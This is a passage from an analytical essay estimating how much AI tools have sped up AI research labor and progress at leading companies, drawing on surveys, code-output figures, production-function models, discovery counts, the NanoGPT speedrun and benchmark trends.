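so the uplift is 2.83x. This is an estimate of serial labor acceleration.

The result depends heavily on *b*, whose value Kwa chose because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. The uplift is 3.5x if researchers spent 60% of their time coding before AI, exactly 2x if they spent a third, and below 2x if they spent 30%.

The formula also assumes a particular answer to how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. The measure of this is again the elasticity of substitution, *s*, and the lower it is, the less extra code helps by itself. Cobb-Douglas assumes that *s* is 1, and the general version is

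*Y = (b × C^r + (1 − b) × O^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1 ÷ s*

Kwa found that the uplift hardly changes even if *s* is low. The table gives Kwa's results and the amount of other work they imply. In every row, researchers produce 8x as much code.

| Elasticity *s* | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Other work, compared with before | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 1.7x | 2.75x |
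| 1 | 8x | 50% | 1x | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 0.3x | 2.91x |

If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, sensible researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. To produce 8x as much code, they would then need AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive. They use the freed time to do 1.7x as much other work, and the total gain is 2.75x. If code can replace other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce 8x as much code. They give up most of their other work, and the total gain is similar, at about 2.9x.

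The close agreement is partly a coincidence. The uplift barely depends on *s* when code output has risen about 7.4x (*e*²), and 8x happens to be close to that. If code output reached 20x, the same calculation would give an uplift of 3.4x for an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0x for an elasticity of 2. Kwa's method will therefore become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

Kwa's estimate is too low because it assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made other work 30% faster, the uplift would be 3.2x. Anthropic has some evidence of help beyond coding. AI may save researchers from some mistakes, though its suggestions do not yet match their best decisions. The company asked its models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's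 choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

### How the uplift could be below 2x

If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, the uplift is the square root of the rise in useful code. The uplift is below 2x only if useful code has risen by less than 4x. Since total code has risen 8x, more than half of the code now written would have to be worthless.

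AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing 8x as much code by 1.83 gives 4.4x after adjusting for this extra length, for an uplift of 2.1x.

Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more of the increase in code per person at Anthropic. That figure was 2.5x its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8x and then 8x over the next two quarters, even though newer models don't seem to write much longer code than the ones they replaced.

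Much of the extra code may also do new things that are barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. AI may speed up writing this unimportant code more than writing important code. If so, Kwa estimates an uplift of 2.3x to 2.7x, or 1.8x to 2.1x after also allowing for longer code.

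All these calculations assume that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits research. They may instead be writing more code because writing it with AI is fun. This effect could grow as AI improves, while the effect of longer code should stay roughly constant.

Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, thinks these effects could be large enough to defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of the remaining code has very little value, useful code has risen only about 2.7x and the uplift is 1.6x, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess.

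In the GitHub study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, lines of code rose by 741%, to about 8.4 times the earlier level, but software releases rose by only 20%. Kwa's formula would give an uplift of 2.9x for that rise in code. Releases are a poor measure of research, and Anthropic's engineers may choose what to write more carefully than the average GitHub user, but the study shows that a large rise in code can go with a small rise in finished work.

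Kwa's own central estimate for the second quarter of 2026, after the March poll, is about 2.5x. Using the first quarter's 5.8x instead would give 2.4x before adjusting for longer or less useful code, well below the 4x that staff reported.

### Pull requests to OpenAI's Codex

Outsiders can examine some of OpenAI's engineering work directly because the code for its coding tool, Codex, is public. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex from April 2025 to June 2026. Adapting METR's transcript method, it gave three AI models each merged pull request and asked how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the same change without AI. It then divided the median of the three estimates among the days on which the contributor had saved changes.

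The result is an estimate of how many hours each person's output on each day would have taken without help. Nobody could produce more than 24 hours' worth in a day without help.

| Quarter | Days in the data | Output worth 12 hours or more | Output worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Third, 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
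| First, 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Second, 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI emphasizes the rise from 2% to 8% over a year, but the 2% represents only two days' work. The rise from the end of 2025 is clearer, from 1% to 8% in two quarters. Anthropic's code output also began rising rapidly in early 2026, so staff at both companies seem to have started getting much more from AI at about the same time.

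Epoch AI treats its estimated hours as an upper bound on the time AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The estimates are also imprecise. On the median pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. METR has compared such estimates with human ones, but its results don't apply here because Epoch AI's models saw the finished code and not the transcripts.

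The way Epoch AI assigned hours to days can also make some days look busier than they were. An engineer who worked by hand for three days and saved everything on the third would appear to have done 24 hours' work in one day. This probably explains some of the long days in 2025, but it can't easily explain the later rise unless engineers also began saving their work less often.

Even on this generous measure, contributors produced less than 12 hours' worth of work on three-quarters of days in the second quarter of 2026, or less than 1.5x an eight-hour day. They may have spent part of those days on private code or in meetings, so their true uplift could have been 1.5x or more. But these figures are hard to reconcile with a typical engineer being four times as productive at everything.

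A reasonable working estimate of serial labor acceleration at the leading companies in spring 2026 is about 2x, with 1.5x and 2.8x both plausible. The acceleration is probably higher now, since staff have better models and OpenAI's researchers used AI much more heavily by August. Anthropic could narrow the range without another survey if it published how its researchers divided their time before and after AI, and how much of their new code is used.

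## Converting faster workers into faster research

Even if AI doubled the productivity of researchers at the leading companies by spring 2026, it did not double the speed of their research, because faster staff don't get extra computing power to test their ideas. An idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so the most promising ideas also need tests near full scale, which use much more computing power. Once people have more ideas ready than they can test, working faster mostly adds to the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

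Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a model, and the final training run and safety tests take three of them. If AI quadruples the speed of everything else, the next model takes a little over five months, which is 2.3 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the company could develop models only four times as fast. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds the same limit in a mathematical model, where the length of the development cycle restricts how quickly improvements can build on one another once research is fast enough.

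### Greenblatt's rule

In an appendix to the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's 4x survey, Greenblatt gives a simple rule for how much of a labor speed-up reaches research:

*research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45*

Labor is the serial labor acceleration, and compute is the computing power available for experiments. Each is a multiple of what the company would have had without AI. The exponents add up to 1, so multiplying both labor and compute by ten would make research ten times as fast. Doubling labor alone speeds up research by 46%, and doubling compute alone speeds it up by 37%.

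Research is only one source of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs, which don't depend on how fast the staff work:

*overall progress = ⅔ × research speed + ⅓*

An uplift of 4x makes research about 2.15x as fast and overall progress about 1.75x as fast. An uplift of 2x makes overall progress about 1.3x as fast. Greenblatt's estimate of Anthropic's uplift in April 2026, 1.55x, gives about 1.27x for research and 1.2x overall.

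The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt also considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table repeats the 4x case with each.

| Labor exponent | Research speed at 4x labor | Overall progress at 4x labor | Labor uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.35x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.65x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

A forecaster who is sure of the uplift can therefore still be very unsure of the pace of progress. With an exponent of 0.7, a true 4x uplift would already have doubled that pace. With an exponent of 0.3, the staff would need to become about five times faster again to double it.

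The two-thirds share is uncertain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result threefold each year, while training compute has grown 4–5x a year. On those figures, better methods account for only about 42% of the growth in effective compute, and a 4x uplift would speed up overall progress by about 1.5x. But the paper also cites an estimate of a tenfold yearly cut, which would put the share at about 60%, close to Greenblatt's.

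The rule gives the speed-up at the moment staff become faster, and it doesn't account for the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labor to sustain the same rate of progress, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). If AI research is similar, the speed-up from a one-time uplift fades as the remaining improvements get harder. This may partly explain why Cotra estimates that keeping progress at twice its former pace would take an uplift of about 10x, which is higher than the 5.3x in the table.

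Experiment compute is growing too, and Kwa warns against looking at labor alone. Under Greenblatt's rule, tripling compute each year multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year (3^0.45). Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5x, research would go 5.1 times as fast. That is probably too high as a forecast, because compute and staff were already growing several-fold a year while methods improved at a fairly steady pace. Much of the extra input would only make up for problems getting harder.

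### If compute is a strict limit

Under Greenblatt's rule, researchers can always make up for a lack of computing power by working faster. It implies that staff working 100 times as fast would do 12.6 times as much research with no extra chips, presumably by choosing experiments better and learning more from small ones. Greenblatt trusts the rule only for increases below about 30x. Sceptics doubt it even at much smaller increases, because they think labor and compute are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

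Strong complements have an elasticity of substitution well below the 1 in Greenblatt's rule. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, the formula becomes

*research speed = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labor + 0.45 ÷ compute)*

If compute stays the same, research can go at most 2.2 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.45), however fast the staff become. The table compares overall progress under the two assumptions, again assuming a third of progress comes from larger training runs.

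| Labor uplift | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.25x |
| 4x | 1.75x | 1.45x |
| 10x | 2.7x | 1.65x |
| 20x | 3.8x | 1.75x |
| No limit | No limit | 1.8x |

At an uplift of 2x the two versions give almost the same result, so a forecaster can't choose between them from what happened in early 2026. They differ greatly at 20x, the uplift that Lifland and colleagues associate with an Automated Coder (AC). In one version an AC would make progress nearly four times as fast, and a Superhuman AI Researcher might follow within months, while in the other an AC would less than double the pace.

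In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from how companies have behaved. Chips have become much cheaper relative to wages, so a company that can easily use compute in place of people should have bought far more compute per employee. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, that ratio should hardly have changed. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, headcounts, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

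The answer depended on how they measured the compute input. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so labor and compute were easy substitutes. They then counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments has become more expensive relative to wages because models have grown so quickly. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so faster staff would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

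Neither estimate deserves much weight. The headcounts included staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed that each company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the elasticity if the true ratio were constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time, especially in the second version, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

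The disagreement is about whether small experiments are a reliable guide to large models. If they are, clever researchers can make progress with little computing power. Companies could test this by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the much cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

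In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If experiments strictly limited research, giving their chips to agents would be a mistake, so the shift hints that they don't. But the starting share isn't public, and it could still be small after a 100-fold rise. Greenblatt's examples of labor uplift also leave out the computing power that agents take from experiments. If agents took 10% of the computing power meant for experiments, the loss would slow research by about 5% under Greenblatt's rule.

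### When progress feeds on itself

The discussion so far has used a fixed uplift, but uplift rises as models improve. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR modelled this feedback loop with seven other economists in the 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments together produce better methods. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data determine how capable the next AI model is, and a more capable model is a better AI researcher. They call the path from efficiency to capability and back to new methods the core feedback loop.

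They ask whether this loop could produce self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no staff or chips. That is a weaker outcome than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capability becoming infinite in finite time. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In the model, an explosion is not guaranteed, because even fully automated research can slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

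Progress speeds up by itself if

*return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better methods > 1*

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people and compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points.

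Suppose researchers double algorithmic efficiency. With a return of 1, research effort must also double to keep the same pace, because the next improvements are harder to find. The doubled efficiency makes the next model 4.5 ECI points better. If each point adds 15% to research effort, 4.5 points roughly double it, and the pace holds steady without any extra people or chips. The pace rises with each doubling if a point adds more than 15%, and falls if it adds less.

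Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with the gains so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no uplift then and 4x by 2026, each point added about 9%. Even 9% is a high estimate, because Anthropic's 4x is probably too high and describes people's work, while the threshold applies to research effort as a whole. Under Greenblatt's rule, 4x labor would mean 2.15x research effort, or about 5% per point.

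On the other hand, the threshold could be too high. If methods improve 10x a year instead of 3x, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the generous estimate of current experience. Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose and a first draft, and adds that Whitfill and Cunningham cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The result is best read as mild evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining by mid-2026.

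An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%, so overall efficiency rises 1.8x. Further gains in the same process cannot raise it past 2x. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and least with designing new kinds of model. Progress could then speed up greatly in coding and mathematics but barely in messier work. In that case, an acceleration inside the companies would be weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

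The model also has a slower loop that runs through revenue. Better AI models earn more, and the company spends the money on chips and data that improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration, but they consider it obvious that it already operates at AI companies. With this loop, progress could speed up even if the core loop is too weak to cause that alone. However, investors still fund most of AI companies' spending, and local opposition has led to the cancellation of data center projects that companies could afford.

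Looking at one company may also understate the feedback. In Burtsev's model, improvements that spread between organizations can make the whole field's progress self-amplifying even when no single organization's progress is. Burtsev also finds that a field can enter this state before anyone can see progress speeding up.

### How much uplift would double Anthropic's pace

The uplift needed to double the pace of AI progress matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses that doubling as a threshold. In the April 2026 system card that reported the 4x uplift, Anthropic estimated that the resulting speed-up in overall progress was below 2x. It estimated that reaching 2x would take "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40x. Anthropic based this on its own unpublished estimates of how progress responds to researchers' output.

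Greenblatt agrees that a 4x uplift falls short of 2x progress but finds it very hard to believe that 2x progress requires a 40x uplift. Greenblatt's own rule gives a requirement of 5.3x, and Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying around 8x. Greenblatt allows that Anthropic may have meant something different by uplift. If the survey mainly captured impressions, answers might average 40x by the time progress doubled, even if staff were not 40 times as productive.

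Anthropic's 40x figure doesn't depend on far-fetched assumptions about research. If better methods supply two-thirds of progress, a labor exponent of about 0.25 would produce it, which is only just outside the range Greenblatt considers plausible. Greenblatt's weights with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.55 would also produce it. Anthropic's staff also know much better than outsiders how often their researchers wait for chips.

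But later evidence counts against the 40x figure. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's October 2026 assessment that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7x as fast. That speedup requires a labor uplift of about 3.7x under Greenblatt's rule, or about 18x with a labor exponent of 0.25. An 18x uplift is far more than the average in any survey Anthropic has published. Most of METR's evidence is secret, so this is a reason to lean towards the lower requirement but doesn't prove it.

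Anthropic would have much less warning if the threshold is a 5x uplift than if it is 40x. The company says it wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. One good model could take it from its reported 4x to 5x, while 40x is more than three doublings away. Greenblatt wants Anthropic to publish its reasoning, even informally, or let outsiders review it in private.

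### What forecasters expect

These models all depend on parameters that nobody has measured well, so METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked people directly. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, which METR published in August 2025, describes their pilot study. They questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events.

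The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median probability was 20% among the AI experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

Participants then said how their answers would change if AI achieved various results by 2027. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would hardly change, at 20.5%. METR concluded that this result alone would settle most of the disagreement. Beating people at day-long research tasks would have changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected it.

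Under Greenblatt's rule, tripling overall progress, as the main question required, takes research four times as fast and a labor uplift of about 12x if experiment compute is unchanged. As of December 2026, the only two-year period left is 2027 and 2028, so progress would have to average three times its old speed from almost the start of 2027. The participants answered before use of coding agents grew rapidly. Someone who accepts METR's finding that Anthropic was already moving at about twice its historical pace in October 2026 should probably give a higher probability than either group did.

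The study was small, and METR calls its results only suggestive. Some participants may have misunderstood the definition of effective compute, and answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

The two groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed that progress would triple, but the gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold speed-up. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI at all, and they expected physical limits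 and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects.

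## Checking whether research itself has sped up

Surveys, code counts and production functions measure or model what goes into research. If AI has made research much faster, results should also be arriving faster, and a forecaster can check that directly. Results already reflect the time researchers spend waiting for chips and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate those effects separately. But results arrive late, because a better method improves a model's scores only after the company has trained the model. Results can also speed up for reasons other than AI.

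### Counting papers

Papers are the easiest research output to count. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang, Ginsparg and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million papers posted to three large online archives between 2018 and mid-2024. They used the wording of abstracts to estimate when each author began writing with a language model, then compared that author's later output with that of similar authors who had not. Among authors who had begun using one, papers per author rose by about 36% in the archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% in biology and 60% in social science.

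Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, up to 89%, which suggests that much of the help was with writing in English. Authors may also have turned to AI when they already had more to write up. Quality is harder to judge than before, because papers in more complex prose used to be more likely to reach a journal, but among papers written with AI they were less likely to.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) identified which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI methods, including machine learning from long before chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Yet the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63% with AI adoption, and scientists' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%.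 The threefold gap in papers can't be attributed to AI alone, since scientists who use it may also have more money and larger teams. The narrowing is a reason not to treat the sum of individual gains as scientific progress, because scientists who use the same tool on the same well-stocked datasets can each publish more while the field learns little more.

Some of the extra papers are nearly worthless. Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted papers that used a large, free US health survey to link one health condition to one possible cause. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by early October. They suspected that AI tools had made such papers easy to mass-produce.

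A forecaster would therefore want a study that gave AI to randomly chosen scientists and measured the resulting products as well as papers. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) appeared to be such a study. It described 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company that had given an AI tool for designing materials to one group of teams after another, in random order. The scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. Prominent economists praised the paper, and newspapers reported it widely.

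The author was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT investigated after a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts. In May 2025 it announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Readers had been unable to check the data because the company was anonymous. The result was also attractive because it combined a clean design, a large effect and measures of quality. A forecaster who had used the paper should remove it entirely instead of giving it less weight, because numbers of unknown origin are equally likely on short and long timelines.

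### Counting discoveries

For *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR avoided relying on papers where they could, and used AI agents to collect public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms. They checked whether the slope of each series changed, treating January 2026 as the most likely date for AI's effects to appear. This method does not require knowing who used AI, so it also captures unacknowledged help. The agents may have made mistakes that METR's checks missed.

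Security flaws showed by far the clearest change. The table shows how many flaws four software makers disclosed. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is a library that encrypts internet traffic.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 to date | Annual pace compared with 2025 | Flaws marked as AI finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8.3x | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 11x | 18 |
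| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8x | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5x | 26 |

The largest multiples start from very small numbers, but the increases at Firefox and Microsoft are very unlikely to be chance. Findings credited to AI account for little of the rise at those two, so either people often don't credit AI or they have also been searching harder without it.

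A rise in the number of flaws found does not mean that the number of important ones has risen as much. At cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws marked as AI finds were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck, whose figures METR cites, found that the number of disclosed flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%. Attackers sometimes take months or years to use a flaw, so the growth in exploited flaws may still catch up.

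In mathematics, the number of new papers is again a poor guide. Combinatorics submissions to the main online archive rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. METR preferred lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up earlier, because nobody could have chosen those problems after finding that AI could solve them. By August, AI had helped settle three items on the lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

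The evidence became much stronger in the autumn. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and by August 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Some 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of a third problem, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

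If solutions to the Millennium problems came at random, averaging one every 26 years, the chance of two in a given ten-week period would be about 1 in 30,000. The chance of two that close together at any point in the 26 years would be under 1%. Mathematics has evidently sped up, at least on famous problems that AI companies choose to work on.

Human expertise still contributed to the proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". METR warns more generally that when a company says its AI needed no expert instructions, experts may still have chosen the problem, trained the model for it or checked the answer.

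### Why algorithms have not followed

METR also collected seven records of progress in algorithms, and none showed a clear change of slope. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the standard chess rating scale since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. The makers of Gurobi, which solves scheduling and planning problems, reported speed gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in their last four yearly releases.

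This matters more for timelines than the other two results, because AI companies improve their models largely by finding better algorithms. It is also surprising, since in January 2026 researchers using a simple AI system reported beating the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried.

METR offers four possible explanations for the uneven pattern. One is that companies have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for this. If spending explains the pattern, progress on algorithms could speed up as soon as someone funds a similar effort.

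Another explanation is that AI is better, relative to people, at some kinds of problem than at others. A third is secrecy, since AI companies have good reason to hide better ways of training models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each announced a few such gains, including a 1% cut in the time it takes to train Google's Gemini. Anthropic also limits how much its public models will help with developing advanced AI, so outsiders may be working with weaker tools than its own staff have. The last explanation is poor data, because a series with missing or misdated discoveries looks flatter than it should.

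Secrecy can't explain why AI has made few visible improvements to Stockfish, because the code is public and the improvements have no commercial value to an AI company. But it could easily explain a lack of visible progress in training methods, so the public record is weak evidence about what happens inside the companies. To tell whether improvements are missing because they are hard to find or because too little money was spent looking, a researcher has to spend the money and see what the AI finds.

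### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR checked whether research had sped up on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Every entry uses eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a set accuracy at predicting unseen text. Entrants may change only the training method, so the contest is a small version of AI companies' search for more efficient training.

*Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classifies all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speed-up. By the summer there were 82 records and the speed-up had reached 33x, according to The Decoder.

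Much of the gain came from catching up with published research. Most of the first 20 records applied existing techniques, and only one contained a new idea, a procedure called Muon for adjusting a model during training. Chinese companies later used Muon in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. A third of the later records introduced something new.

By April 2026, the contest's history listed four records set by AI agents with human partners. All four were real improvements, but METR rated none of the ideas behind them as deep. One agent noticed that the program had not been using one of its own settings, which people had missed for months. These records don't show that AI has shallower ideas than people, because there are only four of them and most of the recent human records were of a similar kind. The teams did not report how much computing power they used or how often their agents failed.

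By August there were five such records, still a small share of the total progress. However, contributors set few records between January and August 2025 and have set them regularly since September 2025. Some of that recovery may be due to undisclosed use of AI.

METR's direct test compares what a dollar buys from AI with what it buys from a person. Two frequent contributors estimated that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR (2026) then ran six AI models on the contest, starting from a record of about 86 seconds, and measured each one's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would have made as much progress as the AI. The AI makes more progress than a person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

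METR spent more than $10,000 and estimated horizons of between zero and $3,000. At the top of that range, the AI's improvement was about 1.2%, or one second. A 31x speed-up would take about 340 successive cuts of 1%, which would cost some $850,000 at the same price per cut. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when measured again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, though METR thought only about 70% of the best models' changes were good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept.

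The agents used their chips wastefully, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. METR doubts that greater efficiency would have changed the result much, because the agents stopped producing useful ideas. This suggests that the difficulty of the work, rather than money, was the obstacle, at least for agents working alone. A person working with an agent might do better than either alone, but METR did not test this.

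Newer models have already improved on these results. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The starting method needed 3,290 steps and the best human method 2,600. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of that gap, and the more recent Claude Fable 5 closed 82%, reaching 2,726 steps after 8.7 days. Contestants publish their methods, so the model could have learned some of the ideas during training.

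Even if an agent set records regularly, it would be unclear how much it could help an AI company. The contest's model has 124 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. METR cites research suggesting that the most valuable methods are those whose benefits grow with scale.

### Whether benchmark scores are rising faster

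Benchmark scores measure the combined effect of everything a company does to improve its models, including the methods it keeps secret. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for an acceleration by fitting several straight lines and upward-bending curves to each of four measures of capability. It then compared how well each one predicted data not used in the fitting. This guards against the common mistake of treating a closer fit as evidence of acceleration, because a more flexible curve will always match past data at least as well as a straight line, even if it predicts badly.

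Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found that progress on ECI sped up from April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% in October 2024. Both changes came before Claude Code existed, so AI agents could not have caused them. A new way of training models can also accelerate progress, and a forecaster who sees an acceleration has to rule that out before concluding that AI has sped up research.

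The next dispute was about Claude Mythos Preview. It was well ahead of earlier models on Anthropic's version of ECI, which probably uses a larger set of benchmarks, but some outsiders thought it was on trend. A commenter on Todd's review of the evidence pointed out that both sides used the same scores from Anthropic. They disagreed about how to draw the trend line.

Anthropic's estimates of the speedup depend heavily on when the trend is assumed to have changed. If it changed with Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. If it changed with Opus 4.6, in February 2026, progress became 4.28 times as fast. The higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, because a single high score at the end of a short series makes the line very steep. Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the old trend,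 compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview.

With only one model above the trend line, nobody could tell a lasting acceleration from a one-time jump. Six months later, METR had scores for several newer models.

### Anthropic's pace in October 2026

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small METR team studied internal Anthropic data to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and whether AI was the cause. The team saw scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and how much computing agents used, and it interviewed about 15 employees.

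METR fitted lines to the scores of Anthropic's best models on the company's version of ECI, before and after October 2025. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before that date and about 29 after it, according to the science-education group Globaia, which read the figures from METR's chart. The ratio of 1.9 is close to the 1.86 that Anthropic had calculated in the spring, so the faster pace had continued for another six months. If Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump of 5.8 points on top of the old trend, scores would have risen only about 21 points over the year.

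| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same comparison under different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's published figure, without the newest internal models | 1.7x |
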